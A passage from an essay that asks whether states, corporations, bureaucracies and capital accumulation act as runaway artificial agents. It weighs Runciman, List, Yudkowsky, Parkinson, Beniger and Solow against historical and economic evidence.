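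There is some evidence that modern states and corporations are easier to copy than earlier institutions. From 1844, British founders could set up a company by registering it, instead of obtaining a royal charter or an act of Parliament, and the register now holds more than five million companies. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because former colonies organised themselves as states on the modern pattern. But copying institutions wasn't wholly new, since Benedictine monasteries across medieval Europe all followed the same short rule.

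One can at least count the spread of these forms. The improvements Runciman describes in his introduction are a poorer measure for his purpose, because people can live longer and earn more without losing control of anything.

### Hobbes's artificial man

Runciman takes his model of the state from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who published *Leviathan* in 1651, just after the English Civil War. Hobbes began with automata, machines such as watches that move by themselves. He reasoned that if the heart is only a spring, the nerves strings and the joints wheels, then an automaton has a kind of artificial life, and people can make artificial animals. The greatest of these is the state, "an Artificiall Man", bigger and stronger than the natural people it protects.

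Hobbes also called the state an artificial person. Runciman explains that a *persona* was originally a mask. An actor speaks the words, but the audience attributes them to the character. Similarly, when a finance minister signs for a loan, the state is the borrower and still owes the money after the minister leaves office. In 2015 the British government finished repaying money it borrowed in 1835 to compensate slave owners, long after everyone involved had died. Publishers Weekly, reviewing *The Handover*, names this ability to pursue purposes that outlive people as one of the superhuman features of Runciman's artificial persons.

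States and corporations also resemble machines in that they work no matter who is in charge. Hobbes preferred monarchy, although he knew that royal families sometimes produced idiots. He thought living under an idiot was better than fighting for ever about who should rule, and he wanted a mechanism that even a fool could operate.

Runciman doesn't think this machine is clever. He rejects the suggestion by the historian of science George Dyson that Hobbes had imagined a distributed artificial mind, because Hobbes never described the state as thinking and believed that people tend to be stupider in groups than alone. The state's advantage is what Runciman calls "superagency", the power to act on a scale no individual could match.

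He illustrates the difference with a management training exercise in which a team has to cross an imaginary river using a few pieces of paper as islands. The team needs its combined strength to bridge the gaps and a shared plan for doing so. Outside the training room, the strength and the plan can come from different people. The migrant workers who built Qatar's stadiums for the 2022 World Cup supplied the strength but had little say in the plan, while the architects made plans and took none of the physical risks.

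### When does a group count as an agent?

The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives conditions under which Hobbes's giant would be more than a figure of speech. An intentional agent needs internal states that represent how things are (its beliefs), internal states that represent how it would like things to be (its goals), and the ability to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs. Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions. None of them requires consciousness. List thinks that firms, courts and states meet them too, and he describes a group agent as a kind of AI system that runs on social hardware instead of electronics.

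His main argument is that social scientists need the idea. Economists explain what firms do by assuming that they pursue profit, and scholars of the Cold War modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List argues that if the best explanation of something's behaviour requires a property, people have provisional grounds for believing that the property is real, as physicists do for gravity. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment don't count as an agent, because treating them as one doesn't improve any explanation. Workers on strike don't count either, because although they act together, each makes their own decisions.

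List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have shown that a company's decisions are not always just its members' decisions added up. Suppose that three directors will launch a product only if it is profitable, legal and safe, and that each director doubts a different condition.

| | Profitable? | Legal? | Safe? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
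| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each question separately and then applies its rule, it launches a product that every director opposes launching. If it votes on the launch directly, it rejects a product that has passed all of the board's tests. A board that wants to be consistent must therefore go against the majority on at least one question, and it may adopt an official position that no director holds.

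This shows that a group's view can be separate from its members' views, but not that the members have lost control, since three directors in a room would notice the odd result and stop. The danger is greater in a large organisation, where a different department may fill in each column and nobody sees the whole table. List takes a real example from Pettit, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing nearly two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet the courts never held any individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm.

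Farrell and Shalizi would resist this way of talking because they deny that bureaucracies have intentions. List could answer Farrell's comparison with a Ouija board by saying that believing in the spirit doesn't help anyone predict more than they could from the hands on the pointer, whereas assuming that a firm wants profit helps an outsider predict much of what it will do. But markets have no goals, so they don't meet List's conditions for agency. The grain market is not an agent, even if every large company that trades in it is one. Runciman's case depends on the agency that Farrell and Shalizi deny, so it can't simply be added to theirs.

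Runciman is warier than List of saying that groups have minds, because people who claim to speak for a group have often used the idea to silence its members. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, argue that corporations and AI agents differ too much for the moral responsibility of one to serve as a model for the other. List defends the parallel between group agents and AI but accepts that there is a large difference, since a group agent is made up of people, while an AI system may need little or no human input once people have designed it and set it going.

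### Corporations as "slow AI"

In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a congress of hackers in Leipzig in December 2017, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "slow AI". The comparison recalls the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything into them, including people. According to Boing Boing's (2017) summary, Stross sees corporations as showing what happens when people build machines to optimise for one kind of growth above any moral consideration. Boing Boing added that technology billionaires who dread AI are really afraid of the businesses they nominally command. Stross wanted to use the comparison for forecasting. If corporations are an early kind of AI, their history may indicate how later kinds will behave.

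But corporations are less durable than Runciman's states. Stross pointed out that the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell from about 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20 by the time he spoke.

Ted Chiang, also a science fiction writer, made a similar comparison that month in a BuzzFeed article, *The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI: It's Runaway Capitalism*. He started from Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang thought technology companies already behaved this way. The strawberry picker lacks insight, the ability to notice that one has become carried away, and he thought corporations lacked it too. In his view, Silicon Valley's capitalists had unconsciously imagined "a devil in their own image".

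The psychiatrist Scott Alexander's reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), accepted much of the resemblance between corporations and future AI systems. He called both non-human optimisers, along with biological evolution, which optimises for reproduction, and politics, which optimises for getting elected. Facebook in a sense "knows" that people value time with their friends offline, because its employees know it, but the company has no incentive to act on it.

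Alexander objected to the conclusion that fears about AI are therefore absurd. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he argued, but nobody concludes that such plants can never exist because stars are the real ones. He also thought the charge of projection was too easy to make. One could equally say that nuclear physicists believed in chain reactions because the project to build the atomic bomb was itself a kind of chain reaction. He traced worries about AI to Nick Bostrom, at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rather than to billionaires in Silicon Valley.

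Several readers told Alexander that he had missed the point, because Chiang was writing about capitalism and used AI only as a way to look at it. They seem to be right about Chiang's main concern, and on that reading capitalism and AI could both be dangerous. But Alexander's list of optimisers is a problem for anyone who argues that the rise of the corporation was a singularity, because if the relentless pursuit of one goal is enough, natural selection qualified billions of years earlier.

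### Kasparov against the world

How dangerous an optimiser is depends partly on how well it achieves its goals. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms a superhuman mind could take. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, much as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

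*Are corporations superintelligent*, an introductory article on AISafety.info, compares companies with each form of superintelligence. Companies can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because this work can be split into tasks that one person can do. But no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, which rules out the first form. Ten thousand average physicists working together probably would not have come up with general relativity as Einstein did, which rules out the third.

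The remaining form is collective superintelligence, which Bostrom's definition limits to groups that far outperform every existing system. Existing systems include today's corporations, so strictly speaking corporations have collective intelligence but are not yet superintelligent. A reader who commented on the copy that AISafety.info posted to the forum LessWrong saw no reason why sufficiently clever organisation could not achieve depth of thought, or even speed. The evidence on speed is discouraging so far. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group post about Bostrom's chapter, describes companies and governments as notably slow compared with the people in them.

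The best-known test of whether many minds add up to a better one is a chess game from 1999. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, played over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people. The team had a day to discuss and vote on each move, with advice from four young players. Kasparov won after four months. Yudkowsky cites the game in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online guide to the problem of making AI safe. He also argues that if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play the board game Go in 2010, when computers still played it poorly, the company could have found its strongest player but would not have played far above that person's level or beaten the world champion.

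Kasparov's victory was closer than this suggests. He said he had never put so much effort into a game, and he admitted to reading the World team's public message board during it. The voters, most of them amateurs, played far better together than almost any of them could have played alone. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, from AI Impacts, reports preliminary evidence that groups often beat individuals of similar average intelligence at cognitive tasks, though Kasparov was far better than his average opponent. Much of the World team's strength came from one adviser, fifteen-year-old Irina Krush, whose analysis the voters usually followed. That rather supports Yudkowsky, since the crowd did well largely by finding a very good player and deferring to her.

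Yudkowsky's example on the other side is that Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any single Boeing engineer could. A Boeing 747 has about six million parts, half of them fasteners. An engineer who spent one hour on each of the other parts, working 2,000 hours a year, would need 1,500 years.

The two cases come out differently because only one of the jobs can be divided. Once engineers have settled the size of a wing and how it joins the body of the aircraft, one team can work on the wing while another works on the wheels. People can't divide up the choice of a chess move this way, because the value of moving a knight depends on where all the other pieces are. Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. Companies are often worse at it than their cleverest employee, and outsiders can often see a better plan than the one a company is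 following, which nobody should expect to do with a superintelligence.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that corporations are already superintelligences. It also rules out a past intelligence explosion, unless organisations turn out to be good at improving themselves. It has much less force against Runciman, who never claimed that states were clever, because a government of mediocre people can still conscript an army.

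### Who can still refuse?

Yudkowsky's second set of arguments concerns control. A company consists of people who would balk if it tried to turn them into paperclips. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of prison. Having a rival's chief executive murdered might benefit a company, but much of the gain would go to people who hadn't taken the risk. Every company also has to deal with other companies, governments and the public, whose members think as fast as its own staff. The Irish Times adds that corporations depend on a legal framework that states create. States can use that power to break up a company, as the United States did with Standard Oil in 1911.

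These checks work less well when the harm falls mainly on outsiders than when the people inside would suffer too. Yudkowsky himself mentions the tobacco companies, which kept finding willing staff for decades after medical researchers linked smoking to lung cancer.

Whether people have given up control of an organisation depends on whether enough of them acting together can still change its course, and on how hard it is for them to do so. A defender of Runciman can also say that the power to refuse exists mostly in theory. A clerk who disobeys an order is likely to lose the job to someone who will carry it out. One vote almost never decides an election. A strike needs most of the workforce, and each worker would prefer that others took the risk. These points are true, but they show only that individuals have little power when they act alone. No individual can change the English language either,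 and nobody calls English a runaway machine.

OpenAI provided an example in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Lewis and Runciman (2023), in *Lewis-Runciman transcript*, began their conversation about the book with this news. Altman was back within five days, after more than 700 of some 770 employees threatened to leave. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him but could not keep him out. The employees' success could be taken as evidence that people do control organisations, although many of them stood to make money from a planned sale of shares and so had an interest in the company's continued growth. The people best placed to stop an organisation may also have the strongest reasons to keep it going.

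States are harder to stop because no higher authority can dissolve them, although politicians occasionally do, as when they divided Czechoslovakia at the end of 1992. But ordinary people have more influence over many states than their ancestors did. In 1780 about 214,000 people in England and Wales could vote, less than 3% of the population, but after 1928 almost every adult could. An eighteenth-century farm labourer had very little control over public affairs to give up, and his descendants gained some during the centuries when, on Runciman's account, people were giving it up.

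Runciman's case is strongest for nuclear weapons. He writes that states have the power to kill everyone, and in a nuclear crisis the decision might take minutes, which leaves no time for citizens to vote or workers to strike. Even then, the decision may depend on someone who can refuse. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided the alarm was false and told his superiors. He later said that his colleagues were all professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and he thought any of them would have reported an attack.

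## Do bureaucracies and firms enlarge and improve themselves?

Companies and governments may not be superintelligent, but they could still have run away if each round of growth or reform had made the next one easier. In self-enlargement, an organisation grows because it is already large, for instance because managers hire assistants who soon need assistants of their own. In self-improvement, an organisation gets better at making itself better. A ministry can easily enlarge itself without improving, by doubling its staff and doing its job worse. An intelligence explosion would need self-improvement, while self-enlargement bears on the loss of control, since nobody controls an office that grows whether or not it is useful.

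### Parkinson's law

The best-known account of how bureaucracies enlarge themselves comes from a humorous essay in The Economist by the naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson (1955). He observed that work expands to fill the time available for it, and concluded that the number of officials in a department is unrelated to the amount of work to be done. His reasons were that officials want more subordinates but not more rivals, and that they make work for each other.

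Parkinson imagined an official, A, who feels overworked. If A resigned, he would lose his pension, and if he shared the job with a colleague, he would gain a rival for promotion. So he asks for two subordinates, C and D, because a single assistant would be almost his equal and his only possible successor. In time C complains of overwork and gets two assistants, and D gets two as well to keep the peace. Seven people now do what A used to do alone. All of them are busy, because every incoming letter goes round the office for drafting and redrafting, until A strikes out the additions and sends the reply he would have written by himself.

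Parkinson's evidence came from two British departments. Between 1914 and 1928, the number of Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569, although the navy lost about a third of its men and two-thirds of its big ships. New technology could explain some of the increase, but Parkinson noted that the technical staff in the dockyards grew only half as fast as the clerks in London. The Colonial Office grew from 372 staff in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954, when the empire was shrinking. He estimated that a department normally grows by about 5.75% a year, excluding war years.

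Parkinson's statistics are weaker than they look. He got 5.6% a year for the Admiralty by dividing the total increase of 78% by fourteen years. The compound rate is only 4.2%, so the Admiralty and the Colonial Office agree less closely than he claimed. The numbers of ships and colonies are also poor measures of work. From 1940 the Colonial Office ran a growing programme of economic development, and preparing a colony for independence probably took more paperwork than ruling it had. A reviewer in *Book Reviews* (1956), writing about a new book on the Colonial Office, compared economists who produce such proofs to "conjurers bringing dead rabbits to life". Parkinson hardly pretended that his proof was rigorous. His formula for the number of new staff divides by the number of units a department administers, so it gives an infinite number for an Admiralty with no ships.

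Even if Parkinson was right about the rate, departments would only grow exponentially, with a scale effect (B) of zero. At 5.75% a year, a department of 1,000 people reaches 2,000 after about 12 years, 4,000 after 25 and 8,000 after 37. For growth to accelerate, large departments would have to grow by a higher percentage than small ones, but Parkinson insisted that the percentage was always about the same.

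Klimek, Hanel and Thurner (2008), in *Parkinson's Law Quantified*, turned his story into a model. Each year a junior official has a probability p of promotion, and each promotion brings in r new subordinates. A fraction γ of the staff leaves early and the rest retire after a fixed number of years. Before retirements, the number of juniors changes each year by the factor

1 − γ + (r − 1)p

Suppose that each year 1% of staff leave and 6% of juniors are promoted, and that a full career lasts forty years. If every promoted official receives two subordinates, the staff grows by 5% a year before retirements and about 4.9% after them, which is close to Parkinson's figure. With only one subordinate each, the staff shrinks by about 1.6% a year. Growth therefore depends on Parkinson's argument that officials must appoint subordinates in pairs. The growth rate does not depend on the department's size,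 so the model produces steady exponential growth or steady decline, but never a growth rate that rises as the department gets larger.

The model derives the consequences of Parkinson's rules, but it can't show that real offices obey them. Klimek and colleagues collected data on a different claim of his, that a committee stops working well once it has more than about 20 members. Across 197 countries and territories, those with larger cabinets tended to have lower human development and less political stability, and the line between above-average and below-average countries fell at around 20 ministers. This correlation may not be causal, because divided countries may be unstable for other reasons and appoint large cabinets to give every faction a seat. But if large cabinets do cause bad decisions, growth undermines itself. Parkinson counted five occasions between 1257 and 1955 on which England's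 or Britain's highest council grew past 20 members and then lost its role to a new and smaller body. Politicians also closed both of his overgrown departments. The Admiralty became part of the Ministry of Defence in 1964, and the Colonial Office merged with another department in 1966.

### The control revolution

A more serious argument for a loop connects the office with the factory. In *The Control Revolution* (1986), the sociologist James Beniger argued that steam power and railways caused a "crisis of control" because goods moved faster than anyone could keep track of them. LibraryThing's page on the book mentions fatal train wrecks and freight cars that went missing for months. People could no longer run a business or a government through personal acquaintance alone, so they restored control with the telegraph, the typewriter, the telephone, punched cards and, above all, bureaucracy.

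Beniger took much of his view of bureaucracy from the German sociologist Max Weber, who died in 1920. Weber described an administration of trained, salaried officials with fixed duties and ranks, who keep written files and apply the same general rules to everyone. He thought it spread because it was technically superior, as a machine is to handwork, and because a capitalist economy needed public business done quickly and predictably. He considered a fully established bureaucracy one of the hardest social structures to destroy. Weber thought offices multiply because they work so well, whereas Parkinson thought they would multiply even if they had nothing to do.

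Beniger, following Weber, saw rationalisation as the complement of bureaucracy, and defined it as destroying or ignoring information to make it easier to process. The grain grades and census categories that Farrell and Shalizi discuss fit that definition.

In a 1995 review of the book, fifteen years before his blog post about the singularity, Shalizi described a loop in which machine industry needs good information technology to manage its fast flows of goods, and better control makes new kinds of industry possible. The business historian Alfred Chandler gave an influential account of how better control helped industry grow. *Beyond Markets and Hierarchies*, by Lamoreaux, Raff and Temin, summarises his view and aims to replace it with a broader one. In their summary, Chandler attributed America's economic success in the twentieth century to large, professionally managed firms, which he thought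 were dramatically more efficient than the small family firms before them.

JoAnne Yates's *Investing in Information* (1991), a history of record-keeping in American firms between 1850 and 1920, provides the most detailed evidence on how the loop worked. The owner of a small firm in 1840 supervised people by talking to them, and used account books mainly to record dealings with outsiders. Railways couldn't operate that way. In the 1850s several found that costs rose faster than traffic as they grew, while competition stopped them from raising prices. The New York and Erie and the Pennsylvania responded with regular reports that let managers compare divisions. Manufacturers later had similar crises after expanding to serve the markets that railways had opened.

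Cheaper office work then allowed organizations to collect much more information. An experienced typist could produce about 75 words a minute, compared with 25 by hand. Printed forms saved clerks from writing out the same explanations every week and kept each figure in the same place, so managers could find it quickly.

But the loop was not automatic. The Illinois Central was once the longest railway in the country, yet it kept minimal records for decades. It had less competition than the eastern lines and earned extra money by selling land that Congress had given it. Its managers preferred personal leadership to statistics until a new president began to change this in 1887. Du Pont, the explosives maker, had its own telegraph line by 1856 but did not use it to control its distant sales agents, who kept cutting prices without permission. Most manufacturers didn't learn from the railways either,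 and had to rediscover the same methods. Yates also thinks fashion played a part, since typewriters and forms became symbols of modern management. Japanese firms later coordinated their work with much less written reporting up and down the hierarchy, so not every growing firm had to adopt the American pattern.

Beniger and Yates give good reasons to believe that industry and administration enlarged each other, but neither measures whether each round came faster than the last, as acceleration would require. Many of the improvements, such as replacing pens with typewriters, could happen only once. Shalizi reads Beniger as saying that the new system was essentially complete by 1920 and that the economy has been in the same phase since, which may be one source of Shalizi's later claim that the singularity was over by 1918. Beniger himself wrote that the control revolution had continued without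 a break. Beniger's account is almost entirely American and, as Shalizi complained, has little about armies, which had more experience than anyone of controlling large numbers of people at a distance.

### How large did governments become?

If bureaucracies enlarge themselves, public administration should take up a growing share of the economy, and in the long run it should do so regardless of what voters want. Econlib's *Government Growth* reproduces figures that Vito Tanzi and Ludger Schuknecht assembled on government spending as a percentage of national output.

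| | About 1870 | 1913 | 1937 | 1960 | 1980 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 12.6 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 34.6 | 46.1 | 55.0 |
| Germany | 10.0 | 14.8 | 34.1 | 32.4 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Sweden | – | 10.4 | 16.5 | 31.0 | 60.1 | 64.1 |
| Japan | 8.8 | 8.3 | 25.4 | 17.5 | 32.0 | 35.9 |
| United Kingdom | 9.4 | 12.7 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| United States | 7.3 | 7.5 | 19.7 | 27.0 | 31.4 | 32.4 |

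Excluding Sweden, which has no figure for 1870, the average rose from under 10% in 1870 to about 40% in 1980. It rose only three percentage points over the next sixteen years. Spending has risen again in many countries since 2000, especially during crises, but far more slowly than in the 1960s and 1970s. Small differences in the older figures mean little, because long-run series sometimes cover only the central government and sometimes include states and towns, according to Our World in Data's *Government spending as share of GDP*.

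The timing of growth in government spending fits wars and political ideas better than a steady internal pressure. Gallegati and Tamberi (2022), in *Long swings in the growth of government expenditure*, studied 17 developed countries from 1880 to 2018 and found three periods of rapid growth, one around each world war and one in the decades after the second. They explain the earlier surges partly by a ratchet, in which spending rises in an emergency and never falls all the way back. British government spending roughly doubled as a share of output between 1913 and 1920, and by 1937 it was higher still. For the postwar surge, Tanzi and Schuknecht (1996) point to Keynesian economics, competition with socialism and new theories about what markets fail to provide. Gallegati and Tamberi find that the link between national income and government spending weakened after the mid-1970s, and connect this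 with a shift of attention from market failures to government failures.

Our World in Data's *Government Spending* attributes the rapid growth in public expenditure between 1945 and 1980 to social spending, much of which goes to pensions and benefits rather than to bureaucrats. A government that doubles its pensions may need few extra clerks. The number of employees is therefore a fairer test of Parkinson's law than spending, although it includes teachers and nurses as well as officials.

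The staff of Britain's central government, including the armed forces, grew about fivefold between 1890 and 1950, according to *The British Central Government, 1890-1950* (Abramovitz and Eliasberg, 1957). That is 2.7% a year, about half Parkinson's rate, over a period that included two world wars. The staff's share of the labour force still tripled, from 2.4% to 7.7%.

More recent figures show much slower growth. Governments employed 18.4% of all workers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2023, only 0.3 points more than in 2019. The OECD's *Employment in general government* describes the share as relatively stable over time. Over those four years, public employment grew by 1.6% a year and total employment by 1.1%. If public employment grew at Parkinson's 5.75% a year, governments would employ every worker in less than forty years. The share also varies from below 10% in Japan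 and South Korea to 30% in Norway, which is hard to explain if officials multiply according to an internal law. Parkinson's mechanism may well operate inside particular offices, but across countries other causes outweigh it.

### Why firms do not evolve

Growth in numbers doesn't make an organisation better at its work. Natural selection might improve firms without anyone understanding how. Firms compete, bad ones go bankrupt, and successful ones sometimes found new firms. Over enough generations, this could in principle produce organisations far better than any person could design, as biological evolution produced the eye.

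Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that it does not, because competition is not enough. His argument relies on an equation by the population geneticist George Price:

change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

Relative fitness is the number of successors something leaves, compared with the average. The covariance is large if things with more of the characteristic also leave more successors. This simple form of the equation assumes that successors inherit the characteristic in full.

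Suppose that half the firms in an industry produce 100 units per worker and half produce 110, an average of 105. Every ten of the more productive firms leave twelve successors, and every ten of the less productive firms leave eight. If the successors are exact copies, the new average is 106. If each successor keeps only 30% of its parent's distance from the old average, the new average is 105.3. By the third generation, the descendants of an outstanding firm retain less than 3% of its original advantage, so further selection has little to build on.

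Yudkowsky thinks real firms are much closer to the second case. A company's character depends heavily on a few people at the top, and they can't split in two when it founds a subsidiary. DNA, by contrast, copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. He calculates that even with copying this accurate, a gene with a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread, and he estimates that corporations have had at most ten. Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, but that alone doesn't make later firms better, just as the loss of stars that burn out early doesn't make later stars last longer.

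The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, makes much the same case and adds that bankruptcy provides little information, because a firm makes millions or billions of decisions and its failure is a single yes-or-no result that doesn't show which of them were to blame. Branwen argues that if firms did evolve, the best ones would copy themselves and take over one industry after another. Branwen also suggests that, apart from gains due to new technology, the average company is hardly more efficient than one of fifty years ago. Branwen gives no data for this claim, and it is difficult to test because adopting new technology well is a large part of good management.

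Runciman observes that people can set up a modern state or corporation almost anywhere. They can easily copy the legal form, but not the skill that makes a particular company successful. Some firms do copy themselves closely. McDonald's has more than 40,000 restaurants, most of them franchised, and trains their managers to follow the same procedures. But such close copying removes the differences that selection needs. Yudkowsky makes this point about tiny self-copying machines, which could not evolve if every copy were identical.

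The argument from selection leaves out imitation. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that when one company has a successful idea, others are likely to adopt it, even if companies don't reproduce. Another reader replied that very few American manufacturers had taken up statistical quality control, although its advocates had been promoting it since the 1930s. The objection is good in principle, since people can copy an idea quickly, but we need evidence to know whether firms do.

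### How much do firms improve themselves?

The economists Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen (2007) interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and scored each firm on 18 practices, such as how it tracked output and rewarded good work. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. But many badly run firms also survived, especially where competition was weak or a family had handed control to the eldest son. Good practices had been public knowledge for years, so firms are evidently slow to copy them.

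An experiment in India shows the same thing more directly. Bloom and several colleagues gave free management advice to a randomly chosen group of textile plants near Mumbai, and productivity rose by 17% in the first year. About nine years after the experiment, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left. Many of the practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had reached other firms. Yudkowsky and Branwen are therefore largely right about copying, although the gains show that people can improve a firm much faster than selection would. The improvement came from outside consultants, and it partly wore off instead of leading to further reforms.

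Toyota is probably the best candidate for a firm that improves its own ability to improve, because it trains ordinary workers to find and correct faults in the production process. In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a failed General Motors factory in California under Toyota's methods and rehired many of the former workers. Quality soon came close to Japanese levels. General Motors could study the factory freely, but it took many years to introduce the same methods elsewhere.

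Firms also learn by repeating the same work. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth about 51,000. This is a feedback loop, because building aircraft makes it easier to build more.

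The loop also slows down. Each doubling requires twice as many aircraft as the one before, at 80% of the labour per aircraft, so a fixed workforce takes 1.6 times as long to complete it. In the growth equation, B is about −0.68, well below the zero needed for steady exponential growth. Forgetting slows the loop further. Linda Argote and two colleagues found in 1990 that American shipyards of the Second World War lost much of what they had learned within a year unless they kept building. A firm can offset the slowdown by spending its savings on more workers and machines, but its growth then depends on how much it reinvests and what each new machine adds.

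## Can markets and capital accumulation run away on their own?

Some writers think that reinvesting its earnings, as a firm does, is enough to make a market economy run away. Most of them use "singularity" to mean growth whose rate keeps rising as the economy gets larger. The boldest version of the claim also includes a loss of control.

### Money that must become more money

Karl Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), distinguished two ways of using money. A weaver who sells cloth to buy bread uses money to exchange one commodity for another, and his purpose is met once he has the bread. A merchant who buys cloth in order to sell it begins and ends with money. Marx wrote this as M–C–M′ (money, commodity, more money), where M′ has to be larger than M because there would be no point in turning 100 pounds into 100 pounds. A merchant who turns 100 pounds into 110 can put the 110 through the same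 process, and no sum is large enough to complete it. The University of Texas at Austin's *The General Formula for Capital*, a study guide to the chapter, describes this circulation as "an end in itself" and therefore potentially limitless.

*Capital Volume II* adds production to the middle of the formula. The capitalist buys materials and labour, workers make something worth more than what went into it, and the capitalist sells the result. Marx held that the increase comes from the workers. In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of 1857–58, he wrote that value increases itself "through exchange with living labour".

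Marx did not expect accumulation to keep getting faster. In *Capital Vol. III Part III* he argued that the rate of profit tends to fall, so capital keeps growing but at a declining rate. He thought this fall also leads to over-production, speculation and crises. Even if a process has no natural stopping point, its growth rate need not rise. A savings account with a fixed interest rate also satisfies Marx's formula.

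The British philosopher Nick Land went much further. His 1993 essay "Machinic Desire" described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that must assemble itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. In "Teleoplexy" (2014), he treated capitalism and artificial intelligence as ultimately the same thing. On a charitable reading, the "invasion from the future" means that expected profits guide investment today, so people who are only trying to make money build machinery that will eventually run without them.

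Both claims have measurable consequences. If capital accumulation is a runaway process, the percentage growth rate of capital or output should rise as the economy gets larger. Land's thesis also implies that machines do a growing share of the work of making machines.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* includes a "network-adjusted private capital share". When someone buys a computer, part of the price pays wages at the manufacturer and part goes to suppliers, who pay wages in turn. The measure traces these payments through the whole supply chain and adds up the part that ends as income from capital. At 100%, machines would be reproducing themselves without paid labour. In the July 2026 update, the share for electronics was flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry was below its level earlier in the century. These figures show no sign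 of a move towards production without paid labour.

### Why accumulation slows down

In 1956 the economist Robert Solow published the growth model that most economists still start from. In it, output depends on capital and labour, and people save a fixed share of output. Their savings pay for new capital while some of the old capital wears out. If capital earns about a third of all income, as it roughly did in rich countries for much of the twentieth century, then doubling the capital stock with the same workforce raises output by only about 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26), because extra equipment adds less when there are no extra workers to use it.

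Suppose output equals capital to the power 1/3, people save 25% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. The last column of the table gives the growth rate in a different economy, where machines have replaced all labour and output is always 0.4 times capital.

| Capital | Output | New investment | Wear | Growth of capital | Growth of capital with full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
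| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 11% | 5% |
| 4 | 1.59 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 5% | 5% |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1% | 5% |
| 11.2 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0% | 5% |

With human labour, growth starts fast and dies away. It stops when new investment only replaces what wears out, which happens when

0.25 · K^(1/3) = 0.05 · K

where K is capital. The solution is K = 5^(3/2), or about 11.2, with output of about 2.24. Saving more only moves the stopping point. If people saved half of everything they produced, capital would settle at about 31.6 and output at about 3.16, some 41% higher, and growth would stop there. Leaving out wear, the scale effect B in the growth equation is −2/3, almost the same as for an aircraft factory that learns by repetition.

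Real economies kept growing, which Solow attributed to an expanding workforce and improving technology. In 1957 he estimated that about seven-eighths of the rise in American output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949 came from technical change and the rest from capital accumulation.

Full automation removes the diminishing returns. Output is 0.4 times capital and 25% of it is invested, so investment equals 10% of capital each year, half of which replaces what wears out. The economy therefore grows by 5% a year and doubles every 14 years, however large it gets. That is faster than the world economy has grown over any long period, and it would be a lasting jump in the growth rate. But the growth rate then stays constant, so B is zero, and accumulation alone does not make growth accelerate even in an economy where machines build machines.

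A weakness of Solow's framework is that it assumes technology improves at a steady rate. Roodman points out that if every input, including technology, responds to the size of the economy, steady growth almost never results, and the model economy tends to explode or collapse. Solow's arithmetic therefore shows that capital can't run away alone, but it doesn't rule out capital and technology running away together.

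### Where more than proportional returns might come from

For growth to accelerate, doubling the inputs that can grow has to more than double output. In 1776, Adam Smith described one way this can happen. In his pin factory, ten workers who each specialised in one or two steps together made more than 48,000 pins a day, while a worker on his own might not have made twenty. Smith added that the size of the market limits specialisation, since a village can't buy 48,000 pins a day.

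The American economist Allyn Young extended this idea into a feedback loop in 1928. A larger market makes more specialisation worthwhile, and specialisation raises output. Because people pay for goods with other goods, higher output enlarges the market. Young remarked that it would be wasteful to make a hammer to drive a single nail, or to equip a factory with special lathes, presses and conveyors to build only a hundred cars.

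Whether Young's loop runs away depends on its strength. Let Y be output and suppose that productivity rises with the size of the market, as Y^γ. Solow's example then becomes

Y = K^(1/3) · Y^γ, so that Y = K^(1/(3(1−γ)))

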